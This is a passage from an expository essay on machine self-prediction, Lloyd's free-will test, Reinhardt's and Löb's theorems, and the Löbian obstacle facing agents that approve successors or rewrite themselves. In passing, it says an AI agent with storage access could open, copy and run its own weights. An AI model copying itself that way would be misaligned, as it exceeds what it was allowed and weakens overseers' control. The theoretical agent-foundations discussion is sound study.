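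If the prediction is a number within a fixed range, and the response stays in that range and varies continuously with the prediction, at least one possible prediction will come true. Scriven misses this when he claims that a contrary person can falsify statistical predictions too. His example is a person who, when told that they will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, does so (100 − r)% of the time, but a prediction of 50% would come true. To falsify every prediction, the person needs a rule that jumps at some point, such as always choosing from the first half if the prediction is 50% or less, and never otherwise.

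The brain researcher Donald MacKay thought that predictions of human choices had a deeper problem, which he called the logical indeterminacy of a free choice. He published a paper on it in 1960 and explained it to a general audience in *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960). Suppose a scientist who knows everything about your brain shows you a written description of it. If the description concerns your breathing, the scientist can allow for the effect of reading it. (For example, if people who expect to take r breaths a minute actually take 10 + r/2, the scientist should write 20.) But if it concerns the part of your brain that will store the description, MacKay thinks the scientist cannot allow for the effect, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description will produce. The description may be valid for the scientist, but you would be wrong to believe it.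 MacKay concludes that it isn't really true, because anyone would be right to believe a truth.

The first part of this argument overlooks that an observer could look for a prediction that already includes the effects of communicating it. Fink makes this reply in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, though he admits that he relies on intuition in expecting a powerful enough algorithm to find such a prediction. Self-printing programs show that a thing can contain its own description without contradiction. But whether a suitable prediction exists depends on how the person would respond to it, and none exists for a person who would always do something other than what was predicted.

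The conclusion about truth is also doubtful, because "Anna doesn't know about her surprise party" can be true even though telling Anna would make it false. Rummens and Cuypers likewise reject MacKay's requirement that a true prediction stay true if the person it describes hears and believes it.

A member of MacKay's audience, Major C. W. Hume, raised a similar objection. Suppose a physiologist calculates that a man will choose prunes, just to be contrary, if he is told that he will choose porridge. The physiologist tells him "porridge" and privately writes down "prunes". MacKay answered that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the man saw it. That may be so, but the man doesn't see it, and he chooses prunes as predicted.

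Hume also asked whether a computer program could reproduce the situation. MacKay agreed that it could reproduce the logic, but thought that nothing could be true or false *for* a computer because only persons have beliefs. Self-prediction as defined above requires only a correct statement, so it doesn't matter here whether computers have beliefs.

### Programs that predict themselves

The simplest program that predicts itself prints "I will output 0" and then outputs 0. It is right on every input.

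A small change also lets any program that always halts predict its own output. The changed program stores its answer z, prints "I will output z", and then outputs z, which adds only a few steps. Even the contrary program C can predict itself this way, although P still predicts C incorrectly. C runs P, reverses the result, prints a prediction that it will output the reversed result, and then outputs it.

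The program makes its prediction before it acts, though it may seem like cheating that it has already worked out its answer by then. People do much the same when they announce what they have decided to do. Ismael argues that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. If someone asks a machine which answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct, so it is free to pick the one with the best consequences.

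A program can also predict its own behaviour by picking an act, printing "I will do this", and then following the printed line as an instruction. Its predictions are always correct, even if it picks its acts at random, so their accuracy doesn't show that the program understands how it works.

Self-prediction becomes a problem when a program uses a prediction of its own choice as an input to that choice. If the program always does the opposite of what it predicted, its prediction is simply wrong. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) proposes a principle of acyclicity for rational agents, which blocks this sort of paradoxical reasoning. A programmer could follow a similar principle by ensuring that the part of the program that makes the choice never reads a prediction of it.

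These examples also count against the philosopher Karl Popper's 1950 claim that no predicting machine can fully predict its own future states, even in a deterministic world. According to Takacs, Popper saw both a physical obstacle and a logical one related to Gödel's theorem, and thought the resulting indeterminacy was necessary but not sufficient for free will.

Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in Popper's paper. Two of them are based on the difficulty a machine has in describing its own act of description and in storing enough information about itself. This difficulty is serious if the machine has to predict the position of every atom in its circuits, but much less serious if it only has to predict its output. A program that always outputs 0, for example, can predict its output with almost no information.

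In Popper's other argument, a machine must predict whether it will later answer a Gödelian question about the consistency of the information it will have by then. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a better predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and so could easily predict its response to this one.

### The cost of simulating oneself

A machine has to make a decision before it can announce it, so the announcement gives no advance knowledge of the decision. The machine might try simulating itself to find out earlier.

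A machine can't simulate its own whole run step by step and then output the result. Suppose the run takes N steps, including the simulation. Simulating all N steps takes at least N steps, and producing the output takes at least one more, so N would have to be at least N + 1, which is impossible. A program that tries this never finishes, because it has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on.

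A machine can predict a decision by simulating just the part of its program that makes it, but Lloyd (2013) observes in *A Turing test for free will* that this is less efficient than simply making the decision. If the decision takes a million steps and simulating each step takes ten, the prediction takes ten million steps, and the machine then needs another million to make the decision.

A shortcut exists if the program does more work than its answer requires. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time, needs about a million additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. A program that can read its own code might discover this formula and use it to predict its output, but it could then output the total directly and skip the additions.

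Lloyd gives every decision-maker a deadline and treats a missed deadline as a "no". Prediction is then computable, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) also notes, because a predictor can run the decision-maker until the deadline. But no predictor can be right about every decision-maker and always finish well before the deadline. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 and which Lloyd applies to decisions.

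To see why, suppose that the deadline is a million steps and that a predictor never takes more than 900,000. A contrary program might need 10,000 steps to write out its own text, up to 900,000 to run the predictor, and one to reverse the answer. That makes at most 910,001 steps, so it meets the deadline and the predictor is wrong about it. A predictor that takes more than 990,000 steps on this program can be right, because the contrary program then runs out of time and its silence counts as "no". (In the theorem itself, the deadline depends on the length of the program and its input.)

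Lewis and Richardson had noticed a similar trade-off in Scriven's argument. The predictor needs enough calculation to work out what the other person will do, and that person needs enough to repeat the predictor's work. How much each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that both can have enough at once, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe this. If the predictor finishes and the other person doesn't, the prediction succeeds, just as a predictor with a hundred million steps could run the contrary program above to its deadline. The box with two lights avoids the problem because it receives the prediction and has almost nothing to calculate.

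### Lloyd's test for free will

Lloyd uses these results to explain why people feel free. He argues that even in a deterministic world, people can't in general know what they will decide until they have thought it through, so their decisions seem open to them.

Lloyd proposes a test of four questions that a person or machine asks itself. Am I a decision-maker? Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that they have free will. Lloyd adds that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself. A smartphone's operating system seems to pass, because it can run any program, given enough memory, and has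 to manage its own use of memory and processing time.

This goes well beyond the theorem, which implies only that a *general* method of prediction must *sometimes* take longer than the decision. The theorem doesn't imply that every decision is hard to predict, or support Lloyd's further claim that prediction takes at least as much effort as the decision on average. A thermostat running a smartphone's operating system can model itself and still predict correctly that it will turn on the heating below 18 degrees. Lloyd also describes a predictable decision of his own. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. How well a particular machine can predict itself therefore has to be tested by experiment, and researchers have begun to do this with language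 models.

Ismael makes a different objection, that computational limits are irrelevant. If you could simulate your decision in advance, you could use the result to decide otherwise, and solving the halting problem wouldn't change that. In her view, the ability to defy any prediction you hear better explains why people think they are free. It may well explain the feeling, but it is weak evidence of freedom, because the box with two lights has the same ability. Rummens and Cuypers argue that freedom doesn't require unpredictability. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed, and you see no reason not to, you can still help freely.

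### The undecided drone

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. He claims that artificial agents are inherently unable to predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them, and that machines which learn their moral principles from examples therefore cannot be moral agents. He argues that a moral agent must be able to reach new decisions in all circumstances and within the time available.

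Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it decides to strike, civilians gather near the target, perhaps as human shields. If the drone fails to reach a new decision, it carries out the old one, so it might kill the civilians only because its calculations never ended. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible.

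The claim about prediction is false as it stands, since some programs predict themselves perfectly. The halting problem rules out a checking machine that works for every possible program, but the drone runs only one. Even if nobody could verify that the drone always reaches a decision, it might still always reach one. Passamonti requires a moral agent to decide, but his argument is about whether somebody else can be certain beforehand that it will.

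Passamonti's requirement that the decision come in time makes the halting problem easier to avoid. The designers can add a timer that aborts the mission if the drone hasn't reached a new decision within, say, two seconds. The drone in the example strikes by default only because Passamonti describes it that way. He might reply that running out of time isn't the same as deciding, but "if in doubt, don't strike" is a reasonable moral principle, and a human pilot who follows it under pressure is surely acting morally.

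The drone learned its principles from examples, but that also makes little difference. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, even if no one understands what it has learned. A system that reasons from explicit rules could more easily get stuck in a loop, but Passamonti leaves open whether his argument applies to such systems.

According to Passamonti, a human operator, unlike the drone, would always reach a decision or leave it to a senior officer. But people sometimes freeze, and a drone can contact an officer too. Lloyd applies the halting problem to every decision-maker that a computer could in principle simulate, including people. If he is right, an argument that excludes machines from morality on these grounds also excludes people.

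A drone that always decides in time may still decide badly. Passamonti points out that nobody can read the principles such a machine has learned or be sure how it will apply them in a new situation. That is a good reason not to trust it with a missile, and it doesn't depend on whether the halting problem is decidable.

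## Whether a machine can know which program it is

Philosophers have used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as well as the halting problem, to separate people from machines. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that the mind cannot be a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a *Gödel sentence*, which the machine cannot prove but which, Lucas claimed, people can see to be true. If so, no machine can prove everything that a mind can.

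The weak point in Lucas's argument is its assumption that the machine is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional as well as Lucas can. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas would have to know that the machine is consistent, and he has no general way of finding out. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that Gödel himself thought his theorems established only that either no machine matches the mathematical output of an idealised mind, or some mathematical truths are beyond such a mind.

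Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, rebuilt Lucas's argument to find out what it proves. Suppose that some program can prove everything Lucas can, and that Lucas can prove both that the program includes basic arithmetic and that he can prove everything it can. Lucas proves only truths, so the program's theorems are all true, and the program is consistent. Lucas can go through this reasoning himself, so he can prove that the program is consistent, and therefore so can the program. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent program of this kind can prove its own consistency.

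Lucas would conclude from the contradiction that no program can prove everything he can, but it only shows that the suppositions can't all be true. Such a program may exist, and Lucas may be unable to prove the necessary facts about it. Benacerraf wrote that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". Watching the program's output wouldn't be enough, because the argument requires the program's text, which the output may not reveal.

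### Epistemic arithmetic

Benacerraf's argument relies on an informal notion of what a person can prove. In the 1980s the logicians William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro studied a more precise version called *epistemic arithmetic*. It adds one symbol, K, to the language of Peano arithmetic. If φ is a sentence, Kφ means "the machine knows φ", where the machine's knowledge includes everything it would ever list if it had unlimited time. The axioms are:

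- The machine knows every truth of logic and every axiom of Peano arithmetic.
- If it knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ.
- *Factivity.* If it knows φ, then φ is true.
- *Introspection.* If it knows φ, then it knows that it knows φ.
- It knows all of these axioms.

The last axiom implies that the machine knows it is factive, which is a stronger condition than being factive. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives simple examples. A machine that lists nothing is factive because it makes no mistakes. A machine that lists every sentence is not factive, since its list includes "0 = 1". A machine that lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic is factive but doesn't know that it is.

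K is an operator that, like the word "not", attaches to a sentence rather than to the sentence's code number. If K applied to code numbers, one could construct a sentence D that is true exactly when the machine doesn't know D, and the axioms would lead to a contradiction. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, attributes results of this kind to Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and others. Treating K as an operator prevents anyone from constructing D.

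### Reinhardt's theorem

So far, the axioms don't imply that the knower is a machine. Suppose some program lists exactly the sentences the knower knows, and let W be the set of these sentences. "φ is in W" is then an ordinary statement of arithmetic, because it means that the program eventually prints φ. The machine *knows its own code* if, for every sentence φ, it knows that "I know φ" is true if and only if φ is in W.

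Reinhardt proved in 1986 that no machine satisfying the axioms of epistemic arithmetic knows its own code. Alexander's version of the proof is short. A method of Gödel's, closely related to the trick behind self-printing programs, produces a sentence G for which arithmetic proves that G is true if and only if G is not in W. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that G is false. Then G is in W.
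2. W contains only what the machine knows, so the machine knows G.
3. Whatever the machine knows is true, so G is true. This contradicts the supposition, so G must be true.
4. The machine can go through steps 1 to 3 itself. Besides logic and arithmetic, they use only that the machine knows G if and only if G is in W, and that G is true if the machine knows it. The machine knows both of these facts, so it can prove G and therefore knows G.
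5. Since the machine knows G, G is in W.
6. But G is true only if G is not in W. So G is false, and the machine knows something false, which contradicts factivity.

A machine that knows its own code can construct a version of the forbidden sentence D, with "not in W" in place of "not known".

Step 4 requires the machine to *know* that it is factive, at least for the sentence G; being factive is not enough. A programmer could still write a program that has both claims among its axioms, because the recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code. But the program would prove G, check its own list, find G there and conclude that G is false. It could then prove every sentence, including "0 = 1", by the usual rules of logic.

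The problem arises even if the machine doesn't recognise W as its own. Suppose that W is the output of any program that lists at least everything the machine knows, and that the machine knows that G is true if G is in W. The machine can reason that if G were false, G would be in W and therefore true. So it can prove G, which puts G in W and makes G false. A machine therefore can't know that an exact copy of itself is always right, even if it thinks the copy is some other machine. Benacerraf noticed this too.

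### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt's theorem implies that the machine cannot know which program is its own, but it leaves open whether the machine can know that *some* program is. Similarly, people often know that somebody broke a window without knowing who did. Reinhardt conjectured that this weaker self-knowledge is compatible with epistemic arithmetic. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000) by showing that a machine can know both that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true.

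The proof is difficult because the obvious approach is circular. To verify the machine's claim that everything it knows is true, we would have to verify everything it knows, including that claim. Carlson splits K into many operators, which Alexander describes in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) as knowledge after different times. A sentence about what the machine knows after a given time counts as known only after some later time, so we can verify the machine's knowledge in stages. The last part of the proof shows that, from certain times on, waiting longer adds no knowledge about earlier stages, so Carlson can erase the times and return to a single K.

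These "times" are infinite ordinals, and Carlson's proof needs ordinals larger than the one Gentzen used to prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Alexander gives an elementary proof with much smaller ordinals, but his machine lacks introspection and knows less about how its own knowledge follows from other knowledge.

Carlson's theorem shows that the axioms of epistemic arithmetic can't refute the idea that people are machines, even for a mind that knows it is a machine, though it doesn't prove the idea. Koellner adds axioms about truth and argues that the resulting system seems to contain everything that Lucas and his allies assume, so that no argument from those assumptions can succeed. Penrose published a different argument in 1994 that uses a stronger notion of truth. According to Cheng, Koellner found that this argument also fails in a system that can express it.

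A machine that knows its own factivity can't know which program it is, even if it knows that it has some code. Cheng explains this by Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can pick out all the programs that list the same sentences as the machine. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the machine can't know a single one of them, since somebody could store the right program in its memory. Reinhardt's theorem implies that the machine still couldn't know that the stored program was the right one.

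### A machine that knows its own code

The alternative is to give up knowledge of factivity. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2014) constructs a factive machine that knows exactly which program it is but doesn't know that it is factive.

For each number n, let Wₙ be the set of sentences listed by program number n, and let Σ(n) be a theory with these axioms:

- the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and the axioms of epistemic arithmetic apart from factivity;
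- for every sentence φ, "I know φ if and only if φ is in Wₙ";
- "I know α", for every axiom α of the theory.

(Alexander's version also covers formulas with variables, which requires a few technical axioms.)

For most values of n, the second group of axioms is false because program n is unrelated to Σ(n). But a mechanical procedure can turn n into a program that lists everything that follows from Σ(n), so by Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some n for which program n itself lists exactly what follows from Σ(n). Alexander takes this n and defines the machine's knowledge as everything that follows from Σ(n). The second group of axioms is then true, because Wₙ is the set of sentences the machine knows.

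The other axioms are also true under this definition. Everything that follows from true axioms is true, so the machine is factive. The argument is not circular, because factivity is not one of the axioms.

The machine can't repeat the argument to learn that it is factive, since by Reinhardt's theorem it would then know something false. The argument depends on a notion of truth for every sentence in the machine's language, which that language can't express. Lucas was right about this machine in one respect. Its sentence G is true, and anyone who follows Alexander's proof can see that, but the machine can prove only the conditional statement that G is true if its knowledge of G would be factive. This doesn't show that people aren't machines, because the person who follows the proof could be a different machine.

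In *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, Aldini, Fano and Graziani look for a case in which a machine of this kind knows its factivity. In one form of their example, program e lists the number of every program that the machine knows lists its own number. By definition, e lists its own number if and only if the machine knows that it does. A machine that knows its own code can work this out, so it knows that if it knows the sentence "e lists its own number", the sentence is true.

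Aldini and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a universal machine that knows which machine it is also knows its own factivity. The example establishes factivity for only one sentence, which the machine already knows. By Löb's theorem, a machine that knows its own code can prove "if I know φ, then φ" only when it can prove φ. Once it has proved φ, the conditional follows trivially, so the machine knows its factivity in this sense for every sentence it knows. It lacks the same assurance about sentences it hasn't proved, such as G.

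### Machines that know about other machines

A machine that can't know both its own code and its own factivity may still know both about another machine. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) proves that infinite families of factive machines exist in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine, including itself, and the factivity of every machine below it in some order. For example, machine 0 knows no machine's factivity, machine 1 knows that of machine 0, machine 2 knows that of machines 0 and 1, and so on.

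The proof extends the construction of the machine that knows its own code. The recursion theorem gives a single program that lists what every machine in the family knows, so all of their claims about codes are true. Induction up the order shows that their claims about factivity are true as well. Machine 0 makes no such claims, so everything it knows is true. Machine 1's claim that machine 0 is factive is therefore true, and so on. Each machine can prove the sentence G of every machine below it, but not its own.

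In another version of Alexander's, each machine also knows its own factivity. It then knows the exact codes only of the machines below it. It knows that it has a code itself, but not which one.

Two machines can't play this role for each other. Suppose A and B each know the other's code and know that the other is factive, and let G be true exactly when A never lists G. B knows that if A lists G, then G is true. A can run B's program until this statement appears, and since A knows that B is factive, A then knows the statement too. As with the unrecognised copy, A can then prove G, and so knows something false. The same argument rules out longer loops.

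An order without loops can still be a problem if it has no bottom. The upward proof requires the order to be *well-founded*, meaning that every sequence of moves from a machine to a lower one must eventually end. In the talk abstract *Well-foundedness of machine knowers*, Alexander (2011) considers an infinite sequence of truthful machines, each of which knows the code and truthfulness of the next. No such sequence exists if the machines understand computable ordinals. If they don't, some orders that aren't well-founded do work, although Alexander's proof doesn't construct one.

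### Programs that read their own weights

These theorems don't prevent a real program from reading its own code. An AI agent with access to the computer that stores its weights can open the weights file, copy it and run it. The agent might need evidence that the file is its own, but a trustworthy operator could tell it so. Alexander's machine has the correct information built in.

A machine also cannot learn everything about itself from its own code. Alexander's machine knows which program lists its knowledge, but, as in Turing's printing problem, it has no general method for confirming that a sentence will never appear on the list.

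Reinhardt's theorem rules out a machine that both knows its own code and is certain that everything it knows is true. This limit hardly matters for current language models. They sometimes say false things, so a model that was certain that all its conclusions were true would be mistaken, whether or not it had read its weights. The theorem matters more for a system that accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms. Such a system might well be free of errors, and it could contain a complete description of itself, but it could not also prove that it never accepts a false sentence.

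In ordinary speech, "whatever I know is true" is a truism, because nobody counts a false belief as knowledge. A machine can accept this and still know its own code if it distinguishes what it *knows* from what it *concludes*. It can be certain that everything it knows is true, and that W is the set of its conclusions, as long as it isn't certain that all its conclusions are knowledge. This attitude seems reasonable for a machine, and most people have it about themselves.

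The theorem also depends on idealisations, though some of them matter less than they appear to. The proof doesn't require the machine to know everything that follows from what it knows, which no real machine does. The machine only has to follow one short argument about a single sentence, and current language models can follow arguments of this length. It also needs only enough arithmetic to reason about what programs print, and a machine that couldn't do that couldn't express a claim about its own code.

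A machine that draws no conclusions from what it knows can know both its own code and its own factivity (that everything it knows is true) without ever making a mistake. One such program lists just two sentences for each sentence φ: "I know φ if and only if φ is on this list" and "if I know φ, then φ", with the program's own code in place of "this list". If "know" means "have on the list", sentences of the first form are true by definition. A sentence of the second form could be false only if φ were a false sentence on the list. But φ is shorter than the sentence about it, so any false sentence on the list would imply a shorter false sentence also on the list, which is impossible because lengths can't decrease forever.

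The most important idealisation is that the machine is perfectly truthful. Suppose instead that a machine lists every sentence it is at least 99% sure of, and that it is 99.9% sure that G is true if it lists G. G follows from this, so the machine should be at least 99.9% sure of G. If it lists G for that reason, it has made a mistake, which it can discover by checking its own list. A machine that claimed to be infallible would then have contradicted itself, but one that expects to be wrong occasionally can correct the error and carry on.

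Gödel considered a similar possibility for people. In a 1951 lecture, which Aldini and colleagues quote, he allowed that some finite rule might produce all the axioms that people find evident. People could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produced was correct, but at most "with empirical certainty", by checking enough examples. He later added that people might even discover by experience a theorem-proving machine equivalent to their mathematical intuition, although they could not prove the equivalence.

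## Whether a reasoner can trust its own reasoning

A mathematician who proved a lemma last year can rely on it today without rechecking the proof. This requires *self-trust*, which means accepting that what one proves, or will come to believe, is correct. Reinhardt's theorem limits self-trust for a machine that knows its own code. Löb's theorem determines how much self-trust any reasoner can have if it accepts only what it can prove from fixed axioms.

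### Löb's theorem

Suppose the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. For any sentence φ, let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". The sentence □φ → φ means that if φ is provable, it is true. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives Löb's theorem in this form: if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The proof works because Peano arithmetic can check proofs. If it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. This fact is itself provable in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □φ → □□φ for every φ. It also proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then so is ψ.

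The method that produced the sentence G in Reinhardt's theorem also produces a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → φ. In other words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It can then continue as follows:

1. L implies □L → φ. Since this implication is provable, a proof of L would give a proof of □L → φ, and adding a proof of □L would give a proof of φ. So □L → (□□L → □φ).
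2. But □L → □□L, so □L → □φ.
3. By supposition □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
4. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic has proved L. It therefore also proves □L.
5. From □L and □L → φ, it proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □φ → φ is then equivalent to the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof, or in other words that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove 0 = 1.

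The same argument applies to any theory with enough arithmetic. If a reasoner could prove "whatever I prove is true", it could prove □φ → φ for every φ, including the false ones, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove every φ. A consistent reasoner can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ itself. Unlike the mathematician with the lemma, it can't conclude φ from "I have a proof of φ somewhere" without finding the proof again.

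Self-trust can be added as an axiom, but only for the old theory. Let T be a theory, and let T+1 be T plus the axioms "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. If everything T proves is true, then everything T+1 proves is also true. But the new axioms don't cover proofs that use them, and axioms that did cover themselves would make the theory inconsistent. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, concludes from theorems like Löb's that every sufficiently expressive reasoning system leaves some logical tasks unresolved. However, T+1 can resolve the tasks that T leaves open because it lacks self-trust.

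Real machines can only search for proofs up to some length, but this restriction helps less than one might hope. For any given φ and k, Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ", because there are finitely many texts of that length and all of them can be checked. If one of them is a proof of φ, then φ is provable, and if none is, the condition is false. However, checking every text is infeasible even when k is a thousand.

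A bounded version of Löb's theorem limits what a general argument could establish, although such an argument would be quicker. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states this version, following work by Andrew Critch. Let φ be a statement about the number k. Suppose a theory proves that, for all large enough k, φ is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then, for all large enough k, φ has a proof of at most k symbols. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ may have to be than the proof of the supposition.

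### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what Löb's theorem means for an agent that wants to build another agent, or to rewrite itself. Imagine a program that runs a chemical plant. It opens a valve only if it has proved, in a theory T, that doing so is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. The old program would like to reason as follows:

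1. The new program will open a valve only if it finds a proof in T that this is safe.
2. If T proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe.
3. So the new program will open a valve only when this is safe.

The old program can establish the first step by reading the new program's code. The second step is self-trust, the claim that if opening a valve can be proved safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the old program can prove this claim for a particular valve only if it can prove that opening that valve is safe. To approve the new program this way, it would have to prove in advance that every valve is safe to open, and then the new program wouldn't need to check anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

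The old program could avoid the second step by predicting exactly which valves the new one will open and checking each of them. But if it can do that, it gains little by handing over. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to approve a successor without knowing in detail what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. (The obstacle isn't only about new programs. If the old one had to justify leaving itself switched on until tomorrow, it would have the same problem.)

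The obstacle disappears if the successor uses a weaker theory. An agent that uses T+1 can take the second step for a successor that uses T, an agent that uses T+2 can do so for one that uses T+1, and so on. But an agent that starts with T+100 can do this for only a hundred generations. Starting with a theory indexed by an infinite ordinal, such as T+ω, doesn't help, because the first successor must use T+n for some finite n, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

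The successors also get worse at mathematics. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, which then grows new ones according to fixed rules. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic plus one level of trust can prove it for all heights, because it proves that Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height and that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

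None of this need matter much if the number of generations is known. A developer who expects at most a million self-modifications can start with T+1,000,000. Anyone who accepts that T proves only truths should accept that T+1,000,000 does too, and the valves are unlikely to depend on the extra axioms.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. For example, it might approve an action if the action is safe *or* if it can prove that the action meets this same condition. The agent can prove that the condition is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the condition for every action, however dangerous. Another example is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. It reasons that its successor tomorrow will make sure of this, so it doesn't need to press the button today. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody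 ever presses it.

This effect is useful when a proof can make its own conclusion true, but not when the conclusion is that a valve is safe, since proving that doesn't change the valve. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. If "both cooperate" is provable, each will find the proof it needs and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate.

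### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some ways for agents to approve successors without running down, but each comes at a price.

One approach uses an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with an axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. The simplest version is inconsistent, because raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ could prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make the axiom of Tₙ apply only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. An agent can check this condition for any given n but can't prove it for all n at once, so it can't raise every index in a proof.

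However, this construction makes the agent believe something almost certainly false. Let χ be the sentence "the condition fails for some n". If the condition never fails, the shift works and T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, so χ is true if T₀ proves it. If the condition does fail, χ is true anyway. T₀ can therefore prove that if χ is provable in T₀, it is true, and by Löb's theorem T₀ proves χ. The agent is then certain that set theory contains a contradiction. If told to search for a contradiction and close a valve once it finds one, the agent would be sure that the valve would eventually close.

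Their second method, called *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom is that if k is above zero, whatever the theory proves about k is true of k − 1. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for at least k − 1 steps. The theory is consistent because the axiom is trivially true when k is 0, and if it is true for one value of k, it is true for the next. Viewed from outside the theory, k could be arbitrarily large, so the trust never has to run out. But it isn't clear what k should mean to the agent, which has to treat its trust as limited by a number it knows nothing about.

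Another approach uses separate rules for actions that affect the world and for changes to the agent itself. The agent must prove that an outside action achieves its goal. It may change itself if it proves that the changed agent will act only on proofs that these same rules are met. It then never has to infer from the existence of a proof that an action is good. But the line between the agent and the world is hard to draw. Installing a new processor is both an outside action and a change to the agent, and an agent forbidden to make some change to itself could build a separate machine with the same effect.

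*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the goal of this work as reasoning about successors without inconsistency or conservatism. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor. This is too strong in general, because an agent can certify a successor that uses a weaker theory, or one whose possible actions it can check one by one.

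### Probability instead of proof

Few agents act only on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This is because the theorem's proof repeatedly infers ψ from φ → ψ and φ, and each such inference can lower confidence. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise may be only 80% sure of ψ.

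Reasoning with probabilities can also lead to paradoxes. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't define truth for its own language. *Walkthrough of definability of truth* explains that a language that could do so could express the liar paradox, a sentence that is true if and only if it is false. A reasoner that is always certain of its exact probabilities has a similar problem. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1". If that probability is below 1, the reasoner is certain of this, so it is certain of G and the probability is 1. If the probability is 1, the reasoner is certain of that too, so it is certain that G is false and the probability is 0.

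In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid this problem. Their *reflection principle* requires slightly less precision. If the probability of a sentence is strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it is in that range. The probability of G can then be 1. The reasoner is certain that the probability is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and above any other fraction below 1 that one could name, but it wrongly believes that the probability is less than 1.

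Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences satisfies this principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) organised the workshop where they worked on the result. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the proof doesn't give a way to compute the probabilities.

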